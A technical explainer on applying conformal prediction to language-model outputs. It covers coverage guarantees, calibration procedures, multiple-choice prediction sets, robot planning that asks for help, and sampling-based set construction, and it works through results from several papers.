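# Conformal prediction for free-form language generation

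## How conformal prediction works, and why free text does not fit it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a stated error rate to a model's predictions. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of candidates that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. Its usual applications are classification, where the answer is one label from a list, and regression, where it is a number. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, attribute its appeal to how little it assumes, since the error rate holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of past cases, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the old ones.

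A large language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct statements, and the probabilities it assigns to its own output tend to be too high. An error rate that holds regardless of how the model works would therefore be very useful. However, standard conformal prediction requires scoring every possible answer, which is impossible for open text.

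### The procedure

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the model and to set the threshold. Suppose a company uses a model to route customers' emails to one of twenty departments, and has a calibration set of n past emails, each labeled with its correct department and none used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lays out the following steps.

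1. Fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly a candidate output y fits a prompt x. For a classifier a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its correct label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated error rate, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.
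4. For a new prompt, score every candidate and return all those at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the prediction set includes every department to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. An email with a probability of 0.95 on one department gets a set containing only that department. An email with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 on three departments gets a set of all three, and the larger set indicates that the case is hard.

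The n+1 in the formula accounts for the new case, and it matters most when data are scarce. With eight calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the procedure returns all twenty departments, a valid but not very useful answer.

### Why the error rate holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Emails from last year are probably not exchangeable with emails from the week after a product recall.

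If we knew the correct department for the new email, we could compute its score and would have 100 scores, 99 from calibration and one new. Because the cases are exchangeable and the same fixed function scores them all, the scores are exchangeable too. Ignoring ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold, the 90th smallest calibration score, exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below it. This means its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The prediction set contains the correct department exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, so coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, is 90 percent.

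For general n and α, the same count gives a coverage of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can raise coverage but not lower it.

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. If the scores were random noise, each department would enter the set with a probability of about 0.9 whatever the email said. The sets would contain about eighteen of the twenty departments, and coverage would still be valid. Useful sets require a good score, so developers have a reason to try several, and in doing so they can break the guarantee without noticing. A developer who compares two models on the calibration cases, keeps the better one and then sets the threshold with the same cases can no longer claim coverage of 1−α, because they used the calibration data to choose the score.

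### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

The 90 percent in the example is marginal coverage, an average over both random new emails and random calibration sets. Coverage can therefore be much higher on easy emails than on hard ones. It can also fall below 90 percent for a particular calibration set, which matters because a company normally calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold.

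Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and scores without ties, the true coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). In the example these are 90 and 10, which gives a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46 percent of calibration sets of this size therefore give long-run coverage below 90 percent, and about 6 percent give coverage below 85 percent. Using more calibration cases narrows the spread.

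A user who cannot accept those odds can ask for a calibration-conditional guarantee: with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting system has error at most α. In symbols,

P( P(error | calibration set) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the calibration set and the inner one is over new prompts. In the simple case, a higher threshold is enough to meet this guarantee. With n = 99 and α = δ = 0.1, the Beta formula moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 94th. This makes the sets larger, and the guarantee requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

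Much of the work on generated text relies on *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a more general method for obtaining the same kind of guarantee. The user first lists a finite number of settings for the system. A setting may be one threshold or a combination of several, such as a minimum quality for each answer together with a rule for when to stop sampling. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds α. The user can choose a setting only if the calibration data provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

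The evidence takes the form of a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few errors if the error rate were above α. When each case is either an error or not, a binomial calculation gives the p-value. If a setting makes 5 errors on 99 calibration cases, the p-value at α = 0.1 is about 0.06; with 6 errors it is about 0.12. Testing many settings makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure has to keep the probability of even one false pass below δ. The Bonferroni correction does this crudely, by dividing δ by the number of settings. With ten settings and δ = 0.1, each p-value must be 0.01 or less, so only settings with at most 3 errors in 99 pass.

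Fixed-sequence testing is usually less wasteful. The user puts the settings in order before looking at the calibration data, typically from the most cautious to the least, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. In the example, settings with up to 5 errors now pass, provided that everything ahead of them in the order passed too. (Five misses in 99 is what a threshold at the 94th smallest score produces, so the two calculations agree.)

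Once the tests are done, the guarantee covers all surviving settings at once, so the user may pick the one that gives the smallest sets, even using the same calibration data to choose. If no setting survives, the method offers no guaranteed system. The framework is attractive for text because it allows several thresholds at a time and does not require the error to fall steadily as a threshold tightens.

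Sometimes "the correct answer is missing" is the wrong notion of error, for example when a case has several true labels and the user cares about the fraction missed. Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaces coverage by the expected value of a loss. Let λ be a threshold for which larger values mean more cautious output, let R(λ) be the average loss on the calibration set, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method takes the smallest λ for which

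(n/(n+1)) R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction again. The guarantee is marginal, and it requires a loss that never rises as λ grows; without that condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. One repair is to charge each case, at every λ, the worst loss it would incur at that λ or any larger one, which is safe but can be very conservative. More recently, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts, a steady loss making the algorithm stable and stability controlling the risk, so that other sources of stability can do the same job.

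### Where text breaks the procedure

All of these methods adjust a threshold on a quantity the system can already compute, which for a classifier is the score of every label. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) list several separate reasons why this approach fails for a language model.

The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, and the last step of the procedure would have to score them all. Conformal prediction can handle the infinitely many possible answers in a regression problem because the numbers with a low enough score usually form an interval, so the system only has to report its two ends. But texts have no comparable ordering. In a radiology report, "there is mild edema" and "there is no edema" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while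 two reports with hardly a phrase in common may agree on every finding. The set of all texts that score below the threshold therefore has no compact description that the system could give a reader.

Free text is also difficult because an answer can have many correct wordings, while standard coverage refers only to the one label attached to each case. If the label is the string "Paris", a set that contains "The capital is Paris" but not the bare word counts as a miss. Calibration suffers too, because a model may spread its probability over a dozen correct phrasings and leave little for the one the annotator wrote. Cases the model can answer correctly then get bad scores, and the threshold becomes looser than necessary.

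Quach and colleagues replace the single label with an admission function A, a rule that marks a generated answer as acceptable for its prompt (1) or not (0). In the radiology task, for example, the rule compares the findings in a generated report with those of an expert. The target becomes a set C(x) that contains at least one answer y with A(y) = 1. This target is sensible, but the guarantee is now about coverage as defined by A, and someone or something has to apply A to every calibration case.

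Lastly, a user can sample responses from the model, and sometimes get the probability of each one, but cannot search the whole output space for every response above a given probability. A correct answer that never appears in the sample cannot enter the prediction set, no matter how loose the threshold is. In classification, by contrast, an infinite threshold always achieves coverage because the full list of labels contains the correct one.

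### Why calibrating each token is not enough

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary, so this one part of text generation is formally a classification problem. Early work started there. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) studied nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text that draws each token from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to some value p. They asked whether that group contains the correct next word with probability p.

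Ravfogel and colleagues ran several models from OPT, an older family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia, and counted how often the group included the actual next word. With p = 0.9, it did so less than 90 percent of the time. The models were overconfident, especially at the steps where they seemed most certain, and larger models were slightly more overconfident. Ravfogel and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set a different p for each level of uncertainty. The generated text was about as good as before. The calibrated version scored 0.933 against 0.920 on MAUVE, which measures how closely machine text resembles human text, and 0.840 against 0.843 on another metric, BERTScore.

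This is informative as a diagnosis of the models, but it does not guarantee the same coverage for a whole sentence. Suppose each token's set has 95 percent coverage and misses are independent. The probability that all 50 sets in a 50-token sentence contain the right token is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Restoring 95 percent coverage for the sentence would take about 99.9 percent coverage at each token, which requires larger sets.

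That calculation assumes independence for convenience, but each token in real text depends on those before it, so consecutive tokens are not exchangeable. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, lists this as one of the two main obstacles to using the method for generation, along with the size of the output space. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their calibration with a single token from each sentence, which nearly satisfies the assumption, and got similar results. This addresses the concern about their measurements but not the problem with generation, where the model continues its own earlier words instead of a Wikipedia author's, so its contexts differ from those in the calibration set after the first few tokens. Later methods give more weight to calibration tokens from similar contexts, but Campos and colleagues point out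 that the resulting loss of coverage depends on a distance between unknown distributions, which is hard to estimate.

Another problem is that these experiments count a token as correct only if it is the one a particular writer used next. A sentence can be true even if every word differs from the writer's, and changing only a date can make it false. Users care about whole answers or the statements inside them, and most later work calibrates at that level. One approach draws several complete answers from the model and returns a set that contains an acceptable one with the chosen probability. The other starts from a single answer and removes doubtful claims so that, with the chosen probability, all the remaining claims are true.

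## Prediction sets over multiple-choice answers

Unlike free text, a multiple-choice question has a short list of possible answers that the system can score one by one. Split conformal prediction therefore applies unchanged, and the results show how informative prediction sets are when the output format causes no difficulty. Robot planners have also used multiple choice to handle open text, by having the model write the options itself.

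### From option letters to scores

The usual prompt contains the question, the lettered options and a closing phrase such as "The correct answer is option:". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. The system keeps only the logits ℓ of the option letters and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

p(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(ℓ_D)).

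Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use the two most common nonconformity scores on medical exam questions. One is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to option y. The other, from adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds p(y) to the probabilities of all other options at least as probable as y. An option gets a high APS score, meaning a worse one, if more probable options already account for most of the probability.

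Suppose the question is which hormone mainly regulates calcium in the blood, and the model produces these (invented) probabilities:

| Option | p(y) | 1 − p(y) | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Calcitonin | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| B. Parathyroid hormone | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| C. Thyroxine | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| D. Insulin | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each score needs its own conformal threshold. If calibration gave 0.83 for the first score, the prediction set is {A, B}. If it gave 0.98 for APS, the set is {A, B, C}. Both sets contain the correct answer, B. The first score applies the same cutoff to every question and gives the smallest average sets if the model's probabilities are accurate. APS instead adds options from most to least probable as long as their total probability does not exceed the threshold. The set can therefore be empty for an easy question, because an option with a probability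 of 0.99 has an APS score of 0.99, which is over the threshold. Implementations often put the top option back, which cannot lower coverage.

Both scores require the letter probabilities, which some companies do not release, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study. One substitute is to ask the question many times and use the frequency of each answer, as in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025). Frequencies are coarse, however, and if the samples miss the correct option on more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold reaches its maximum and every set contains every option. Another is to ask the model to state a probability for each option. These numbers may be poor, but poor scores make the sets larger without reducing coverage.

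### Early results with LLaMA-13B

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, on 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They averaged the probability of each answer letter over ten prompts with different worked examples, and used 1 − p(y) as the score, where p(y) is the average for answer y. They split each subject's questions evenly between calibration and testing, and did this 100 times.

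Coverage reached its 90 percent target in every subject, but the sets were large, averaging about 3.3 of the four options across subjects. The average ranged from 2.4 in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would produce sets averaging about 3.6 options, or 90 percent of the four. In formal logic, machine learning and college chemistry, the sets narrowed the choice no more than random scores would have. Lowering the target to 80 percent reduced the average to 1.6 in marketing but only to 3.2 in formal logic, which is again what random scores would give.

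Set size still helped show which answers to trust. In every subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small, and in most subjects single-option sets were correct close to 90 percent of the time. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found the same pattern with InternLM-7B and proposed that benchmarks report uncertainty alongside accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which breaks the exchangeability assumption. With a threshold from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83 percent instead of the intended 90. The model tended to give the correct letter a lower probability in business ethics, so the threshold excluded it too often. Coverage fell less when thresholds were swapped between related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

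### What set size tells when accuracy is high

Small open models still produce large sets on MMLU. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a 95 percent coverage target. Three of the methods produced sets averaging 2.60 to 2.65 options, but the share of sets with more than one option ranged from 54 to 78 percent. Average size is therefore a poor summary for anyone who plans to act on single-option sets and send the rest to a person.

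Users who rely on single-option sets need to know how often those sets are wrong, which the coverage guarantee does not directly give. If a fraction s of questions get a single-option set, the guarantee only limits the error rate among them to α/s, because every set that misses the correct answer could be a single-option set. With α = 0.05 and 22 percent single-option sets, that limit is about 23 percent. In practice the errors are usually more spread out, but users have to check this on their own data.

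Suppose a more accurate model answers 96 percent of questions correctly and the user sets α = 0.1, for a coverage target of 90 percent. Returning the top answer every time would already exceed the target, so calibration raises the probability cutoff until coverage falls to about 90 percent, which leaves some sets empty. If the cutoff is 0.8, for example, a question whose best option has a probability of 0.75 gets no answer. Average set size then drops below 1, and doubt is indicated by an empty set rather than a large one.

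To get shortlists from this model, the user has to choose an α below its 4 percent error rate. With α = 0.01, the threshold depends on calibration questions that the model got wrong. If the model was confidently wrong on them and gave the correct option a probability of perhaps 0.01, the threshold falls to about that level, and the prediction sets for many easy questions include extra options. This α also requires at least 99 calibration questions.

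Results for more recent models on harder questions fall between these cases. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, over four rounds. Each model stated a probability for every option, and the system averaged the three models' probabilities and applied the usual score. Majority voting after the debate was right on 67 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the domain. All three models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and in 82 percent of these the prediction set at α = 0.05 did not consist of a single option. A system that acts only on single-option sets would have sent those cases to a person, but it would still have acted on the other 106 or so.

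Among questions that reached a single-option set before the last round, accuracy was 90 to 97 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to selection rather than better reasoning, since the system answers the questions that are easier for it. They also found that simple cutoffs on the top probability, or on how spread out the probabilities are, caught about as many errors as the conformal version. The conformal version adds a coverage guarantee and a list of candidates for the person who takes over. However, the guarantee applies to a round fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover stopping at the first single-option set.

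Set size can also fail to reflect uncertainty. When Machcha and colleagues removed details from medical questions that were essential to the answer, the sets grew only slightly. Adding an explicit option to abstain had a much larger effect, although part of that may be because the set had one more candidate to include.

### Pruning the options and asking again

*Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) removes every answer option outside a conformal set, assigns new letters to the rest and asks the model again. If the set is empty, has one option or includes them all, the first answer stands. The coverage guarantee applies to the shortened list but not to the second answer.

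Vishwakarma and colleagues tested three small open models at α = 0.05 on versions of MMLU with 4, 10 and 15 options. The table gives the average set size and the change in accuracy in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes in accuracy.

| Options | Llama-3-8B: set size, change | Phi-3-mini: set size, change | Gemma-2-9B: set size, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.56, −0.19 | 2.21, −1.19 | 2.94, +0.07 |
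| 10 | 5.53, +1.47* | 4.36, +3.13* | 7.79, +0.13 |
| 15 | 7.69, +2.11* | 6.64, +4.62* | 11.71, −0.20 |

With four options, pruning did not help. With more options, it helped the two models whose sets eliminated about half the options, but not Gemma-2, whose sets kept most of them. The largest gain, 6.4 points, came on a task where Llama-3 had to pick the right software tool out of 15. Of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options, nine showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. The number of significant gains rose to 13 with scores from a separate small network trained to make the sets smaller. On MMLU-Pro, Phi-3 improved by about one point from 36.4 percent, a relative gain of 3 percent.

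When pruning uses the model's own probabilities, the occasional small losses must come from questions that the model answered correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest instead that pruning sometimes removes the correct option. But a non-empty set always contains the model's top option, so if the correct option is missing, the model's first answer was already wrong.

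Pruning can also save money. In one experiment, a conformal step chose which tables to describe in the prompt before GPT-4 wrote database queries. This cut the average number of tables from 7.3 to 2.7 and the cost by 45 percent. Accuracy was 32.5 percent against 32.0 percent, a difference of one query in the 200 tested.

### When the model writes the options

All these experiments gave the model a list of answer options. A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" has no such list, and if there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, choosing the metal one is dangerous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that turns such open instructions into multiple-choice questions.

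1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four different possible next steps.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model sees the list and chooses a letter, and the program records the probability of each one.
4. A conformal threshold turns these probabilities into a prediction set.
5. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set, or to supply the action if none of the listed ones is right.

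Scoring each option by the probability of its letter works better than scoring it by the probability of the whole sentence, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. In simulated tasks, the options varied most in length when the instructions included vague quantities, such as "a few blocks". On these tasks, sentence scoring produced sets that averaged 4.1 of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time. With letter scoring, the sets averaged 2.2 options, and the robot asked for help 79 percent of the time.

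Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and a calibration-conditional guarantee with δ = 0.01, so they had to aim for an error rate of about 11 percent to guarantee 15 percent. In office kitchen trials with a target of 85 percent, the robot settled on a correct plan 87 percent of the time and asked for help 67 percent of the time. It completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not the robot's ability to perform it. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. When GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM 2, it favored the letters D and E regardless of content. The robot still settled on a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, but it asked for help in 86 percent.

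For multi-step tasks, KnowNo scores a plan by its least confident correct step and calibrates on complete plans, so the error rate applies to the full sequence. Later planners kept the multiple-choice format. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model reason about the ambiguity before it scores the options, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) treats a plan as a series of multiple-choice questions.

The coverage guarantee still holds when the model writes the options, provided the same model and prompt produce them in calibration and in use. Each case is then an instruction together with its generated list, and these cases are exchangeable if the instructions are. But the guarantee means less, because "an option not listed here" counts as the correct label whenever all four written options are wrong. Suppose the model writes an acceptable option for 70 percent of instructions. With α = 0.1, at least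 20 percent of all instructions must then get a set that is correct only because it includes the fifth option. KnowNo can still succeed with such a set because a person nearby knows what they wanted. But someone who asks a factual question gains very little from learning that the answer may not be on the list.

Set size also becomes harder to interpret. If a person asks for a soda and the options include a Coke and a Sprite, either would do, but a set containing both still triggers a question. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to such cases by calibrating on the most probable acceptable option, so that the set contains at least one acceptable action. Two options that describe the same action in different words would also inflate the set, and KnowNo relies on its prompt to prevent this. Generating more than four options would make a correct one more likely to appear, but it would also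 produce more duplicates.

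## Sampling responses until the set is likely to contain a correct one

KnowNo's model writes four options for every instruction, clear or not. Varying the number makes more sense for open questions, because an easy question may need only one response while a hard one may need twenty. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate when the system stops sampling, so that the set contains an acceptable response with probability at least 1−α.

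### Why a fixed number of samples is not enough

Suppose that every response to every prompt is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then k responses are all wrong with probability (1−p)^k, and keeping this at or below α takes

k = ⌈log α / log(1−p)⌉

responses. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1 the answer is seven. Six responses would all be wrong 11.8 percent of the time, and seven 8.2 percent.

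Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many samples a system needs, because real prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0.05. The average p is 0.325, slightly higher than before, yet seven samples contain no correct response about 35 percent of the time. This failure rate is 0.2 percent on the easy prompts and 70 percent on the hard ones.

Calibration solves this without knowledge of p. For each calibration prompt, the developer counts the responses up to and including the first acceptable one. This count is a nonconformity score, and the usual conformal threshold on it gives the number of responses to draw for new prompts. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold in this example would settle at 32. The error rate is then below 10 percent, but the easy prompts get far more samples than they need. If the system could recognize the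 two kinds of prompt, it could also meet the target with 19 samples on average, by drawing 5 for the easy prompts and 33 for the hard ones. No system can observe a prompt's difficulty directly, so the stopping rule has to use something computed from the responses, such as their probabilities.

### The algorithm

The algorithm uses three functions, each with its own threshold. Q(x, y) estimates the quality of a response y to the prompt x, S(y, y′) measures how similar two responses are, and F(C) expresses confidence that the set C already contains an acceptable response. Starting from an empty set, the system repeats these steps:

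1. Draw a response y from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality Q(x, y) is below λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any response already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Stop if F(C) is at least λ₃.

The system also stops when it uses up its sampling budget, and it then returns the current set. Discarded responses count toward the budget. Only calibration uses the admission function.

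For Q, Quach and colleagues use the probability the model gives to the response, adjusted for length because longer texts multiply more probabilities together. If the response has |y| tokens and probability p(y|x), then

Q(x, y) = exp( log p(y|x) / ((5+|y|)/6)^0.6 ).

For S they use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They compare four versions of F:

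- First-K counts the responses drawn so far and never discards any.
- First-K+reject also counts them, but discards near-duplicates.
- Max takes the highest quality of any response in the set.
- Sum adds up the qualities of all responses in the set.

A chest X-ray from their experiments shows how the Sum rule works. Calibration had set λ₃ to 28.2 × 10⁻⁵, a tiny number because a report of several dozen words has a very low probability even after the length adjustment. The first two generated reports had qualities of 1.45 and 1.98 in the same units, which add up to 3.4, so sampling continued. The third had a quality of 536 and ended it. The admission function accepted the third report and neither of the others. (Even that report was imperfect. It described scarring only at the top of the right lung, where the radiologist had found it on both sides, and the labels used for the comparison do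 not record the side.)

On another X-ray, the scores of the first four reports added up to about 25.5, just short of the threshold. The fifth brought the total to 72, so the system stopped sampling, but none of the five reports was acceptable. A set whose confidence score passes the threshold may still contain no correct response, and calibration only limits how often this happens.

### Setting three thresholds together

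Ordinary split conformal prediction sets one threshold, but this method sets three, and they affect each other. For example, a stricter similarity limit makes the set less repetitive, but it can discard the only correct response if that response differs from a wrong one by a single word. The system may then draw more samples to reach λ₃, or stop without a correct response.

Quach and colleagues handle this with Learn then Test, treating each configuration (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃) as one setting. A calibration prompt counts as a miss if the final set contains no acceptable response. If a configuration misses on m of n prompts, its p-value is

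P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ m ),

the probability of so few misses if the true error rate were exactly α.

Twenty values for each of the three thresholds make 8,000 configurations, too many for the Bonferroni correction. Pareto testing, the method used here, uses part of the calibration data to find the configurations worth testing, which are those that no other configuration beats on both error and efficiency. It orders them from most to least likely to meet the target, then applies fixed-sequence testing to them using the rest of the data.

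From the configurations that pass, Quach and colleagues choose the one that minimizes

½ × (average set size) + ½ × (average share of wasted samples).

A sample is wasted if the system draws it after the first acceptable response. If it draws ten responses and the fourth is the first acceptable one, the wasted share is 0.6. This share cannot exceed 1, while a set can hold up to 20 responses, so weighting the wasted share and set size equally in practice favors small sets over fewer samples.

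The result is a calibration-conditional guarantee that at most a fraction α of the sets lack an acceptable response. If the sampling budget is too small for the chosen α, no configuration passes. The prompts have to be independent draws, so the guarantee does not cover successive turns of a conversation. The tokens within a response may depend on one another.

### Results with models from 2023 and earlier

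Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a budget of 20 samples and δ = 0.05.

| Task | Model | When a response is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports (MIMIC-CXR) | An image model joined to GPT-2 small | An automatic labeler assigns it the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
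| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation |

They repeated each experiment 100 times with new random splits of the data. The average error often matched the target and never exceeded it. This is good evidence that the method is valid and not very wasteful, but the average doesn't fully test the guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows about five in 100 calibrations to exceed the target, and the average cannot show whether more did.

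On TriviaQA, Max and Sum produced sets less than half the size of those from First-K, averaged over the values of α that the method could usefully reach. Most of this reduction seems to come from removing duplicates rather than from using the model's probabilities, because First-K+reject, which stops after a fixed number of samples, produced sets similar in size to those from Max and Sum. A model asked a trivia question often gives the same short answer repeatedly, and First-K keeps every copy. Reports and summaries rarely repeat word for word, and on those tasks First-K's sets were about as small as the others.

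The stopping rule mattered more for the number of samples. Max wasted far fewer samples than Sum or First-K on the tasks with longer texts, and First-K+reject remained wasteful despite its small sets. This kind of reduction fits the example with easy and hard prompts, since a rule that depends on the responses can stop early on easy ones.

The experiments also used many labels. Each TriviaQA trial used about 4,400 questions to choose and test configurations, with up to 20 answers to judge per question. String matching can judge these answers automatically, but a hospital could hardly ask radiologists to judge tens of thousands of generated reports.

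### Reducing the number of labels

*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) presents SCOPE-Gen, which addresses this problem by separating steps that the earlier algorithm combines. SCOPE-Gen first generates a set of responses and then shrinks it with two filters, each with a single threshold.

1. The generation step draws responses until a running score passes the first threshold. The score can be a count, or a sum or maximum of qualities with a term added that grows with every draw.
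2. The diversity filter starts with a random response from this set. It then repeatedly adds the response least similar to those already selected, until the next one would be too similar.
3. The quality filter goes through the remaining responses from best to worst and stops when quality falls below its threshold.

The final set contains an acceptable response only if the first step generates one and neither filter removes the last one. The probability of success is therefore a product of three factors, and each can have its own error rate:

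1−α = (1−α₀)(1−α₁)(1−α₂).

For α = 0.3, Kladny and colleagues give most of the allowed error to generation. Generation may fail to produce an acceptable response for about 25 percent of prompts, and each filter may then remove every acceptable response from about 3.5 percent of the sets that still had one. They set each threshold by ordinary split conformal prediction on a separate part of the calibration data. For the filters, they use only prompts whose set still contains an acceptable response.

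The method needs fewer labels because each step builds its set by adding responses in a fixed order. The set becomes acceptable once it includes the first acceptable response, and later responses cannot change that. If the fourth response is the first acceptable one, an annotator can stop after four. Some configurations of Quach and colleagues' algorithm discard that fourth response and keep a later one, so calibration needs labels for all 20 responses.

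Kladny and colleagues compared the two methods 300 times, using 600 calibration prompts and α = 0.3. The table gives the average number of labels per calibration prompt, the average size of the final set, and the share of calibrations that produced no usable thresholds. Each cell lists the earlier method first and SCOPE-Gen second.

| Task | Labels per prompt | Set size | Failed calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
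| TriviaQA | 6.6, 2.9 | 2.0, 1.2 | 0%, 0% |
| Radiology reports | 20.0, 4.2 | 14.4, 7.4 | 24%, 20% |
| News summaries | 20.0, 3.5 | 6.7, 3.7 | 2%, 6% |

For radiology reports, this reduces the total from 12,000 labels to about 2,500. With its budget lowered to 10 samples, the earlier method still used more than twice as many labels per prompt as SCOPE-Gen, and 82 percent of its calibrations on the radiology task failed. The lower budget also applies to new prompts, whereas SCOPE-Gen can limit the samples it draws in calibration and exceed that limit on new prompts.

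Comparing the set sizes requires more caution, because SCOPE-Gen's guarantee is marginal, while the earlier method's is calibration-conditional. An error rate of at most β₁ with probability at least 1−β₂ implies marginal coverage of at least (1−β₁)(1−β₂). To match 70 percent marginal coverage, the earlier method had to use a stricter target, such as an error rate of 28 percent with 97 percent confidence. Part of the difference in size therefore comes from its stronger guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise describes guarantees on the average as typically tighter than those that hold with high probability.

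The comparison in the table also uses the Sum rule. With Max, the earlier method gave smaller sets on some tasks. The radiology results cannot be compared directly between the two papers, because Kladny and colleagues found that only about 30 percent of generated reports matched on all 14 labels and adopted a more lenient criterion. They also used only automatic judges, so the claim about saving experts' time is based on label counts rather than a trial with experts.

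### Conf-Gen and its weaker assumptions

SCOPE-Gen and the algorithm before it both aim to produce a set with at least one acceptable response. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this goal. Its framework applies a selection rule with a single threshold λ to a prompt and a sequence of generated outputs. The rule may return a set, a shorter sequence or a single output, and a higher λ makes the result more cautious. An admissibility function A then scores the result, for example as 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 if not.

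Calibration chooses the smallest λ for which the average admissibility on the n calibration cases is at least (n+1)(1−α)/n. This is the conformal risk control formula, rewritten for a quantity that should be high instead of a loss that should be low, but it works under different conditions.

| Condition | Conformal risk control | Conf-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising λ | Never lowers A in any single case | Never lowers the expected A of the new case, given two calibrated thresholds |
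| Continuity | A is right-continuous in λ | The smallest λ that reaches the target exists |
| Values of λ | A bounded interval | Any set of values that includes infinity |
| Exchangeable cases | Required | Required |
| The most cautious λ always meets the target | Required | Required |

The first row shows the main change. Suppose a system asks a series of increasingly capable models a question and returns the first answer whose confidence score exceeds λ. Raising λ sends more questions to stronger models, which should improve the answers on average. But a stronger model occasionally gets a question wrong that a weaker one got right. Conformal risk control excludes such a system because of these individual reversals, while Conf-Gen allows them.

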